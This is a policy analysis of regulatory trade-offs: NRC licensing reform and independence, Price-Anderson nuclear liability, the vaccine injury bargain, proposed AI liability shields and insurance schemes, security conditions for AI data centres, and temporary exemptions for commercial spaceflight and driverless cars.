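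Under the order, the NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months, and on extending an existing reactor's life within a year. The deadlines can be paused only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees, so a slow review would cost the agency money, much as missed deadlines threatened the FDA's budget. The NRC could still meet a deadline by rejecting an application, but the order requires a timetable that lets "a reasonably diligent applicant" get through the process successfully, which puts some pressure on the NRC to approve applications as well as to decide quickly.

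The NRC was already getting faster before the order. Six days after the order, it approved a revised NuScale design, following a review that took less than two years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September 2026 that the agency was getting closer to the 18-month target but would take longer if safety required it (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

The order also made the NRC reconsider how it limits radiation. Its rules set maximum doses and require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA rests on a model in which every extra dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The model is hard to test at low doses because scientists can't easily tell which cancers radiation caused.

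ALARA matters because the dose limits are well above what workers normally receive. A nuclear worker is allowed up to 50 millisieverts a year. Under a common version of the model, each year at that limit adds about a 1 in 400 chance of a fatal cancer. Workers with measurable exposure at American reactors have averaged roughly 1 millisievert a year, which would add about a 1 in 20,000 chance. If the model is wrong at low doses, that second figure may be too high, and some of the money spent reducing exposure may have achieved nothing.

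In July 2026, the NRC proposed to replace ALARA with specific required precautions that get stricter as doses approach the maximum. Nieh said this would remove ambiguity without changing the standards for workers and the public (McDermott, 2026). But two senior Democrats wrote in a letter that the proposal would let some employers average workers' doses over several years and let operators request higher public limits in certain situations (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). So the general limits would stay the same, but some people could legally receive more radiation in a given year.

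Senator Patty Murray, one of the two Democrats, had asked the NRC to allow more than 45 days for public comments on the radiation rule. Nieh (2026) refused, writing that 45 days was sufficient.

### How much had changed by late 2026

Regulatory relief can take as long to arrive as a safety duty if an agency has to write the rules for it. The NRC's rewrite covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. The order required the NRC to propose its new rules within nine months, and the radiation proposal was almost five months late. The order's 18-month deadline passed on 23 November 2026, but Nieh had said in September that the work would continue "well into next year".

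| Change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53 | Adopted |
| Use of test results from Energy and War Department reactors | Final rule announced in October |
| Faster hearings for contested licences | Final rule announced in October |
| Narrower role for the independent safety committee | Direct final rule announced in November |
| End of ALARA | Proposed in July |
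| Less reporting of non-emergency events; changes to staffing and earthquake rules | Proposed by September |

Part 53 is the framework that Congress ordered in 2019. The older rules assumed a large water-cooled reactor, so makers of reactors cooled by gas or molten salt had to seek exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their designs. Part 53 lets applicants show in other ways that a design is safe. An early draft ran to more than 1,000 pages, and many developers thought it would be harder to use than the old rules.

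The new hearing rule creates three tracks. The NRC expects most disputes to take about a year and the simplest about six months, Newsroom America reported.

The safety committee, a group of outside experts, has advised on reactor hazards since the 1950s. Trump's order required the NRC to cut it to the minimum the law requires. Under the November rule, the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The change could save time on familiar designs, but someone must first decide which designs are familiar enough to skip the committee's review.

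A lot therefore depends on the September proposal and others like it. Martucci (2026), in *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*, describes a 339-page document that would also let standard design approvals last indefinitely. Murray and her colleague Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC how the changes would affect safety in combination, what would make it restore a rule it had removed, and whether it had postponed any inspections to make time for the rewrite. They were in the minority and could not force an answer, but Democrats will control Congress from January 2027.

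### Reactors that the Energy Department authorises

A developer can also start with a test reactor authorised by the Energy Department instead of the NRC. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects for a pilot programme and aimed to have at least three reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four did, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). The last, built by Aalo Atomics, reached criticality less than eight months after groundbreaking.

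This is far faster than Vogtle, but Aalo ran a "zero-power" test, which produces almost no heat. The test showed that the company could build a working core quickly, but not how a plant would behave after years at full power or whether its electricity would be affordable.

The programme also brings back the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1974, because the department is promoting the same reactors whose safety it approves. It has already stopped using ALARA. Trump's May 2025 order said that when the department has tested a design, the NRC should consider only the new risks of commercial use.

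The NRC's final rule is more cautious. Developers can submit the department's test results, but they must still show that they meet NRC requirements and point out any difference that might affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The NRC will still judge the commercial project independently, at least on paper.

### Who controls the regulator

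In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hanson said he was given no cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). A White House spokeswoman defended the decision by saying that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

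A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interprets the decision as applying to the NRC too. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the Court addressed only the trade commission, though similar protections elsewhere now look precarious. NRC commissioners who doubt a reactor's safety can therefore no longer count on keeping their jobs if the president disagrees.

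The NRC must also send new regulations to the White House for approval. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that Trump's orders had compromised the agency's political independence. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". The order also called for job cuts, though it allowed the NRC to add staff who license new reactors. Cuts elsewhere in the agency could leave fewer people to inspect reactors after they open.

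This looks like the problem that McCubbins and colleagues described, since the president could veto any bill to undo the order. Legislators who supported the ADVANCE Act agreed to faster reviews by a commission whose members the president could not freely fire. They got faster reviews, but the commission changed, partly because of a court decision that the act's drafters could not have prevented.

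### Clean power against independence

The first argument for loosening the old licensing system is that nuclear power reduces deaths from air pollution. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal. If regulation stopped companies from building more reactors, it may have caused many more deaths than it prevented.

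The loss depends on what people burned instead. *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimates that in Europe coal causes about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour and gas about 2.8, with nuclear far below both. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, it would save about 190 lives a year if it replaced coal but only about 22 if it replaced gas, not counting the effects of climate change. Delaying a reactor today therefore probably causes fewer deaths than it did in the 1970s.

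It is harder to show that regulation kept reactors from being built. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the Vogtle project, and orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made regulation much stricter. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also mattered. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to costs such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy regulators, so regulation may still have contributed to the rise, but the finding is evidence that safety hardware wasn't the main cause.

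Some supporters of nuclear power also want the NRC to be independent. Judi Greenwald, president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, told Utility Dive after Trump fired Hanson that undermining the agency's independence would damage the work needed to expand nuclear power. Foreign buyers and local residents may trust a design partly because the NRC approved it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which is much more critical of the industry, argued in *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025) that independence helps prevent disasters.

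Japan's experience supports both worries. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, its nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster partly on collusion between regulators and the industry. Japan then shut down all its reactors. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the cold killed more people than the accident did. By that estimate, the loss of nuclear power was the most harmful effect of weak regulation.

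So someone who cares mainly about the deaths from coal and gas should want faster approvals and an NRC that stays credible. The NuScale review suggests the agency could speed up without giving the president more control over it. Supporters of the order have to argue that such progress would have been too slow or too limited.

### Federal land in return for secure AI

In January 2025, President Biden tried to offer AI companies easier construction in exchange for security duties. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites where companies could build data centres for training frontier models. Companies that won the competition for these sites would get help with federal permits, with the aim of having the data centres at full capacity by the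 end of 2027.

In return, the leases would require companies to follow security standards covering their buildings, computer systems and model weights (the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves). Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Companies would also have to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate the national security and other serious risks of models developed or run at the site. They would report who was investing in the project, and the government could exclude investors it considered dangerous.

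The order also required companies to secure enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, plan to share spare computing capacity with small firms, and pay market value for the land. Each condition made the offer less attractive and gave a later president another reason to cancel it.

Trump revoked the order in July 2025, after 190 days and before the departments had leased any site under it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) gave the order's diversity and climate requirements as the reason and did not mention model security. The replacement, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers federal land, faster environmental reviews and financial support, but no longer requires companies to secure their models or have them evaluated.

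The administration did call for high-security data centres in its AI Action Plan that month, but for military and intelligence agencies, as Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) notes. Another order, in June 2026, set up voluntary security evaluations of frontier models before release, but the government can't use them to create licences or permits for AI systems, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*.

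### Are faster permits worth enough?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants to revive the trade. Its *Special Compute Zones* proposes areas where companies could quickly build data centres of at least five gigawatts, as much power as several large reactors produce, if they protected their models against hackers working for foreign governments. IFP argues that this protection would benefit the public but that a company paying for it alone would fall behind its rivals, so the zones would offer faster permits to make up for the cost.

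The value of easier licensing depends on what is holding a project back. *Compute in America* (Datta 2025) identifies permitting delay and the risk of lawsuits as the main barrier, and gives the example of a power line that took about a decade to get approved. But it also mentions that GE Vernova, a major maker of gas turbines, was sold out until 2030, and a permit is of little use to a company that can't get turbines.

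Suppose permits take 36 months and turbines take 48, and the company can wait for both at once. Cutting the permits to 12 months saves no time, because the turbines still take 48. If the government could also get the turbines delivered in 30 months, the company would save 18 months. Datta suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give some orders priority, and also tying that help to security conditions. Priority for turbines might be worth more than faster permits, though it would delay deliveries to other buyers.

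Some evidence suggests that companies will accept expensive conditions to build faster. According to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026), large technology firms had committed by May 2026 to pay for grid upgrades and new power sources, while Washington offered them faster permits and federal land. But the firms needed the power anyway, whereas extra security might slow their research. The government also used its bargaining position to protect other electricity customers, not to make AI safer.

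The larger problem is that companies can already get faster reviews under the July 2025 order without accepting security duties, so they have no need to accept them in exchange. The Environmental Protection Agency has also proposed letting data centres and power plants start some construction before they have air-pollution permits, as Deceleration's *Data Centers Could Start Construction Before Receiving Air Permits* describes. To restore the incentive, the government would have to reserve the fastest route for companies that accept the duties, either by slowing down the others or by offering something new. Even then, companies could instead build on private land in a friendly state, or abroad.

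A permit also gives the government leverage only until the data centre opens. After that, the company has what it wanted, as the Bell companies did once they entered the long-distance market. A lease is better because the government remains the landlord and can require regular security tests for as long as the company uses the site. But the company could copy its model weights to a data centre elsewhere, so the lease would have to require it to protect the weights wherever it stores them.

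Even in a signed lease, the security terms would depend on the administration in office, because the government can usually waive conditions that only it has the right to enforce. Congress could require these terms in any lease of this kind and require an outside auditor to publish whether each company meets them. A president could still neglect enforcement, but could not cancel the terms by executive order.

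## Limits on liability in return for insurance and reporting

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear plant owners could owe the public for an accident and required them to carry insurance. In 1986 Congress protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits, set up a compensation fund and required reports of injuries. Legislators have since proposed similar trades for AI.

The legal protection can be a liability cap, a no-fault fund or a safe harbour. A cap sets the most a firm can owe, so victims of smaller accidents can still recover their full losses. A no-fault fund pays injured people without making them prove that anyone was careless, and usually restricts their right to sue. A safe harbour protects firms that meet a stated standard, and may give nothing in return to people whose claims it blocks.

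### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would sell only $60 million of coverage per plant. The 1957 Price-Anderson Act required owners to buy that coverage, added $500 million from the government and capped liability at the total. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with payments from other reactor owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

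| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Insurers of the plant that had the accident | $0.5 billion |
| Pooled payments | Owners of 95 reactors, $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners, $7.9 million for each reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

The site insurance cost an average of $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident that costs more than $500 million, and never more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. Collecting the full $15 billion would therefore take more than six years. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims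 don't have to prove carelessness.

No accident has yet required money from the pool. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, and their adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses straight away. This supports the argument that the act gets money to victims faster than ordinary lawsuits would. Damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, but the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Victims would have to ask Congress for the rest, and the act doesn't say where the money would come from.

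Reactors below 100 megawatts do not join the pool. Six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors at one plant could share a single policy of at most $74 million. The government would cover further damage up to a limit of $560 million, which has not changed since 1957. This is another case of policy drift, and it matters more now that many companies want to build small reactors.

The act's authority to cover new reactors used to expire periodically, which gave Congress a chance to renegotiate. But reactors that were already covered stayed covered, so a lapse threatened the nuclear industry less than a lapse in drug fees would threaten the drug industry. In 2024 Congress extended the authority to 2065.

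### The size of the subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay to insure the damage above it. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value in 1990 by extrapolating from what insurers charged for smaller amounts of cover. They put it at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation, which reduced the second figure to about $2.3 million.

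For a one-gigawatt reactor, a subsidy of $22 million a year is about 0.28 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $2.3 million is about 0.03 cents. If the lower estimate is right, the subsidy is too small to explain why anyone built a reactor. The industry still considers the cap essential, perhaps because investors care more about a small chance of losing everything than about the average cost. Both estimates depend on guessing the odds of accidents larger than any the United States has had.

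### Did reactor owners police one another?

Every owner may have to pay for someone else's accident, so each has reason to want the others to be careful. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety lessons. After operators had been sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute helped to remove the utility's two top executives by taking its ignored warnings to the company's board and the NRC.

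The institute seems to have been effective, but the pool probably wasn't the reason companies founded it. They did so in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, when an owner's maximum payment into the pool was only $5 million per reactor. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, and other owners feared that another accident would lead the government to close their plants. Trout himself lists fragile public trust and the threat of regulation among the reasons self-policing worked.

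Insurance did give the institute some extra influence. The owners' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to belong to the institute. But the requirement to carry that insurance comes from a rule the NRC added after Three Mile Island, not from Price-Anderson.

### The vaccine bargain

Between 1978 and 1981, parents filed nine lawsuits against makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had caused brain damage. By the mid-1980s, they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

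Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, people who believe a covered vaccine injured them must file a claim with a federal compensation programme before suing the manufacturer. If the injury appears on an official table and began within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Claimants can reject the result and sue, but a manufacturer that made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings isn't liable for unavoidable side effects.

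The compensation system and the limits on lawsuits could not begin until Congress passed a tax to pay for the compensation fund, which it did in 1987. Manufacturers therefore could not get protection from lawsuits before victims had access to compensation. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Because riskier vaccines are taxed at the same rate, the tax gives manufacturers no reason to make safer ones.

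The act also required doctors to report certain injuries, and in 1990 the government set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System to collect the reports. Anyone can submit one, so the system cannot show by itself that a vaccine caused an injury, and campaigners often misuse the raw numbers. The system is more useful for finding patterns that scientists can then check. In 1999, reports of bowel obstruction led officials to stop recommending a new rotavirus vaccine less than a year after its approval.

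The act also required the government to promote safer childhood vaccines and report to Congress every two years, but the government did much less to meet this duty. In 1998 it disbanded the task force responsible. Twenty years later, when the health department searched for the reports in response to a lawsuit, it could not find any.

### Bruesewitz and the results

Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures after a dose of the combined vaccine in 1992, when she was a baby. The fund rejected her claim, and her parents sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle's vaccine business. They argued that the company should have sold a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the 1986 act bars all claims over a vaccine's design.

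The majority thought Congress had left vaccine design to the FDA and other parts of the federal system. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the FDA does not require companies to keep improving approved vaccines, so no one would make them do so. Manufacturers did introduce a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in the 1990s, under the liability limits, but earlier fear of lawsuits may have prompted some of that work.

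The bargain largely achieved its aim of keeping manufacturers in the market. Several childhood vaccines ran seriously short in the early 2000s, but mainly because of production problems and companies' business decisions. By 2025, people had filed more than 28,000 claims with the fund, which had compensated about 12,000 of them and paid out roughly $5 billion.

The programme is also out of date. Congress capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and has not raised the cap since, though inflation has cut its value by about two-thirds. The law still allows only eight special masters, the officials who decide claims, and many people wait years for a decision.

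The act's effect on public trust is unclear. Supporters think a fund reassures parents that they will get help if something goes wrong, while critics say protecting manufacturers makes people suspicious. A record 3.6 per cent of kindergarten pupils had an exemption from a required vaccine in 2024–25, but exemptions had many causes, including the politics of the pandemic.

In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised to overhaul the compensation programme, and Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to end the manufacturers' protection from liability. The next month the health department revived the task force on safer vaccines. In January 2026 the department reduced the number of vaccines it recommended for every child. The secretary can add injuries to the official table by regulation, so the programme could change a great deal without a new bargain in Congress.

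### Liability shields for AI developers

In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a system of private governance. The government would license private bodies to certify frontier developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Ball worried that courts would otherwise set safety standards case by case, after harm had occurred and without much technical knowledge. Several bills proposed a similar trade.

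| Proposal | Claims it would have blocked | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, first version (2025) | Injury and property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional | Get the model certified by a private body |
| RISE Act, US Senate (2025) | Errors when a professional uses AI to serve a client, unless the developer was reckless or worse | Publish technical information and the model's instructions |
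| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Catastrophes, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish test results |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that the bill's first version would protect even a company that noticed serious faults in a certified driving system and put it on the road anyway. It also warned that private certifiers might lower their standards to win customers. The bill's supporters replied that independent experts could update standards faster than a legislature.

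The bill's author agreed to weaken the shield so that courts would presume a certified developer had been careful, but a victim could rebut this with evidence. The bill still stalled in committee in May 2025. A later version, which is now law according to CalMatters' *SB 813*, created a commission to write voluntary standards for AI auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no liability shield among that version's provisions.

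The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed SB 813 even when it included the liability shield, which was supposed to benefit them. This was partly because they disliked the bill's unclear standards and its exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have exempted a developer from liability for a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would also have waived its publication requirements for a model that the developer did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. It did not require insurance or set up a fund for victims.

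OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, calling the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". The bill's sponsor had described it as OpenAI's initiative, but in May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

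Both companies then endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which became law in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but no protection from lawsuits. Illinois therefore got stronger duties without giving up liability. This is evidence that the safety bloc, in terms of the earlier three-bloc example, had a good chance of winning the duty alone, at least in Illinois.

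### Damage larger than the developer's assets

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its model has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. A precaution costing $150 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $500 million of damage a year, far more than it costs. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of just $50 million a year. The threat of lawsuits alone would therefore not lead it to buy the precaution, even if victims always won.

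Reddy goes further in a newsletter on insurance and AI, arguing that once possible liability exceeds what a firm can pay, extra spending on safety saves the firm nothing. That is true of a precaution that cuts the damage from $500 billion to $400 billion, since the firm goes bankrupt either way, but the firm still has a reason to make the accident less likely, because it wants to survive. A complete shield from liability would remove that weaker incentive and prevent victims from recovering anything from the firm's assets.

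So a shield against the largest catastrophes gives up less deterrence than it seems to. But the Illinois shield would have started at $1 billion of property damage. Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $900 billion while the legislature was debating the bill. A company that size could pay for many billion-dollar accidents, so the prospect of paying should make it more careful.

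Trout would use a cap differently. Frontier developers alone would be liable for catastrophic accidents, even if they had been careful. Their liability would be capped well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to insure the whole amount. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably not make developers any more careful. In the example above, if the premium matched the risk, the precaution would cut the premium by $200 million a year, so the developer would buy the precaution.

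That works only if the insurer can tell that the precaution halves the risk. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of accidents, inspect developers and press for better rules, as nuclear insurers have done. In his later *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he accepts that insurance can make its buyers less careful and tries to identify when it reduces harm overall. Companies that underestimate their risks may also move fastest, and a premium would make them pay according to the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own.

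No insurer could easily cover $200 billion, since nuclear insurers provide only $500 million per site. If AI developers formed a pool, five frontier developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the $15 billion that ninety-five reactors can raise at $158 million each. A catastrophe could also destroy confidence in all AI companies just when they owed the money. Reactor owners mostly served separate areas, so they could share safety information without helping a rival, whereas AI developers compete directly.

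With AI, it would also be harder to say which accidents the insurance covered. A release of radiation is fairly easy to recognise, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) by Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme like Price-Anderson but introduce it in stages. It also recommends that the government first collect data on AI incidents so that insurers can set prices.

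### Where lawsuits work better

Even if lawsuits cannot deter a huge catastrophe, that does not justify shielding developers from liability for smaller harms. If a chatbot gives one patient dangerous advice, the developer can afford to pay damages, and the patient's family may well find out what happened. Courts also see many such cases, so they can learn which precautions are reasonable. Shavell thought liability should work well under roughly these conditions.

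Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* would nevertheless block many claims of this kind. A patient could still sue a doctor who relied on a faulty AI system, but usually not the system's developer. The developer would have to publish the system's known weaknesses and update that disclosure within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new fault. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

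The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that this was blanket immunity and said the disclosures would help professionals choose their tools. Doctors who had to pay for mistakes would also have a reason to avoid unreliable products. But the developer is usually better placed to prevent further errors, because a doctor can't retrain a model and may see only one of the hundreds of errors that the developer could find by looking across hospitals.

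Small accidents can also expose weaknesses that might later cause a large one. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may show that it ignored a warning. In 2024 Weil proposed that courts award extra damages when a modest accident could easily have been a catastrophe, so that a developer would pay for some of the larger risk while it still had the money. Courts could not award those damages if a liability shield blocked claims over the smaller accident.

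A legislature could instead leave ordinary claims unchanged, as the House AI draft of 2026 would, and cap liability only for losses above a large amount of compulsory insurance. Developers would get less relief and would have to pay premiums before any accident. None of the three bills that offered them a liability shield required them to buy insurance.

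## Temporary exemptions in spaceflight, automated vehicles and AI

A temporary exemption suspends a rule for a few years or for a limited number of products. In return, the company warns its customers, reports what happens or writes a "safety case", a document presenting the evidence that its product is safe. An exemption makes most sense for a new technology, when nobody yet knows which rules would help. But the public benefits only if the exemption ends and somebody uses the experience to write better rules.

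Congress made a trade like this for private spaceflight in 2004. It has since postponed the end date eight times.

### Passengers who fly at their own risk

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 let the FAA regulate the safety of people on board private spacecraft, but barred it from using most of that power for eight years. The FAA could still protect people on the ground and restrict a design or practice that had seriously injured or killed someone on board, or nearly done so. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, Congress expected passenger flights to begin soon and wanted to see enough of them to know what rules were needed.

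In return, companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and that the government has not certified it as safe. Passengers must then consent in writing. They and the company must also waive claims against each other, so passengers largely give up the right to sue as well as the protection of regulation.

The U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* lists every change to the end date of this "learning period".

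| Law signed | New end date | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 | Passenger flights had taken longer to begin than expected |
| September 2015 | 1 April 2016 | Stopgap in a temporary aviation law |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 | More time for the industry to mature |
| September 2023 | 1 January 2024 | Stopgap in a temporary spending law |
| December 2023 | 9 March 2024 | Stopgap in a temporary aviation law |
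| March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | Stopgap in a temporary aviation law |
| May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Short extension while Congress considered longer ones |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Industry said it still had too little experience |

Congress has extended the original eight-year period to 23 years. Lack of experience was a good reason to wait at first, because companies made only 15 licensed or permitted human spaceflights between 2004 and 2020. But they made 27 more between January 2021 and June 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), and Congress kept extending the period even as that reason became weaker.

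The one fatal accident happened in October 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight after the co-pilot unlocked part of its braking system too early. The co-pilot died and the pilot was badly hurt. The accident allowed the FAA to write a rule during the learning period, but it didn't write one, and the accident investigators had not recommended any new regulations.

By May 2025, no paying passenger or government astronaut had died on a commercial flight, but too few flights had taken place for this to be strong evidence of safety. Of the 51 flights by then, 36 were suborbital, and the SpaceShipTwo accident gives those a failure rate of 2.8 per cent. The other 15 or so went into orbit without a serious accident. Even if each orbital flight had a 1 in 20 chance of killing the people on board, 15 flights in a row would all be safe 46 per cent of the time. NASA requires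 the spacecraft that carry its astronauts to have an estimated risk of no more than 1 in 270, and it will take many more flights to tell whether they meet that limit.

### What the learning period taught

In 2015 Congress ordered a series of reports on whether the commercial spaceflight industry was ready for regulation. The FAA published a list of signs of readiness in 2017, but set no targets for them. An independent review by the RAND Corporation later found these signs too vague for a scientifically valid assessment.

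RAND also found no sign that the moratorium itself had helped companies agree on voluntary safety standards, though it was meant partly to give them time to do so. Much of what companies learned stayed private, because they were reluctant to share accident data that might help competitors and the law gave them no special protection if they shared it with the government.

In 2023 both RAND and the FAA recommended letting the moratorium end. The FAA wrote that "the United States is ready for the sunset of the moratorium". The companies that fly people into space unanimously disagreed. A SpaceX executive told the Senate that early rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage", and an industry advisory committee thought it could take decades for flights to become routine enough to regulate.

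The companies had some reasonable arguments. Their vehicles differ so much that a rule suited to one could be useless for another, and the FAA was short of staff. A fatal crash could also ruin a space tourism company, so these companies already have a strong reason to be careful. But RAND pointed out that new companies may not know enough to be safe even if they want to be. The government can also write rules about results, such as a maximum level of risk, without dictating a design.

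The FAA expected a rule to take about five years from April 2023, when it set up an expert panel with 18 months to give advice. If the remaining three and a half years of work cannot begin until January 2028, passengers will have no new protection until mid-2031. The FAA could shorten the wait by drafting the rule now. According to *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026), the agency was busy with other launch rules in November 2026, and had proposed changes on aborting flights and on re-entry risks ahead of a larger licensing overhaul in 2027.

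### Cars without steering wheels

American carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt a manufacturer from some of those standards, usually for up to two years and for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. The manufacturer must show that the exempted cars would be about as safe as ordinary ones.

The cap matters mainly for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, because some of the standards assume a human driver. A company that adds self-driving equipment to an ordinary car doesn't need an exemption, so Waymo could build a fleet of several thousand.

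A cap limits the harm a bad design can do, but it also limits the evidence about the design's safety. Suppose a company has 2,500 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year. At the average American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, they would be involved in one or two deaths a year. At twice that rate, they would be involved in about three, and it could take years to notice the difference. With 90,000 cars, there would be 54 deaths a year at the average rate and 108 at twice that rate, so the danger would be obvious within a year, but only after dozens of extra deaths. This favours raising a cap in stages as the evidence improves.

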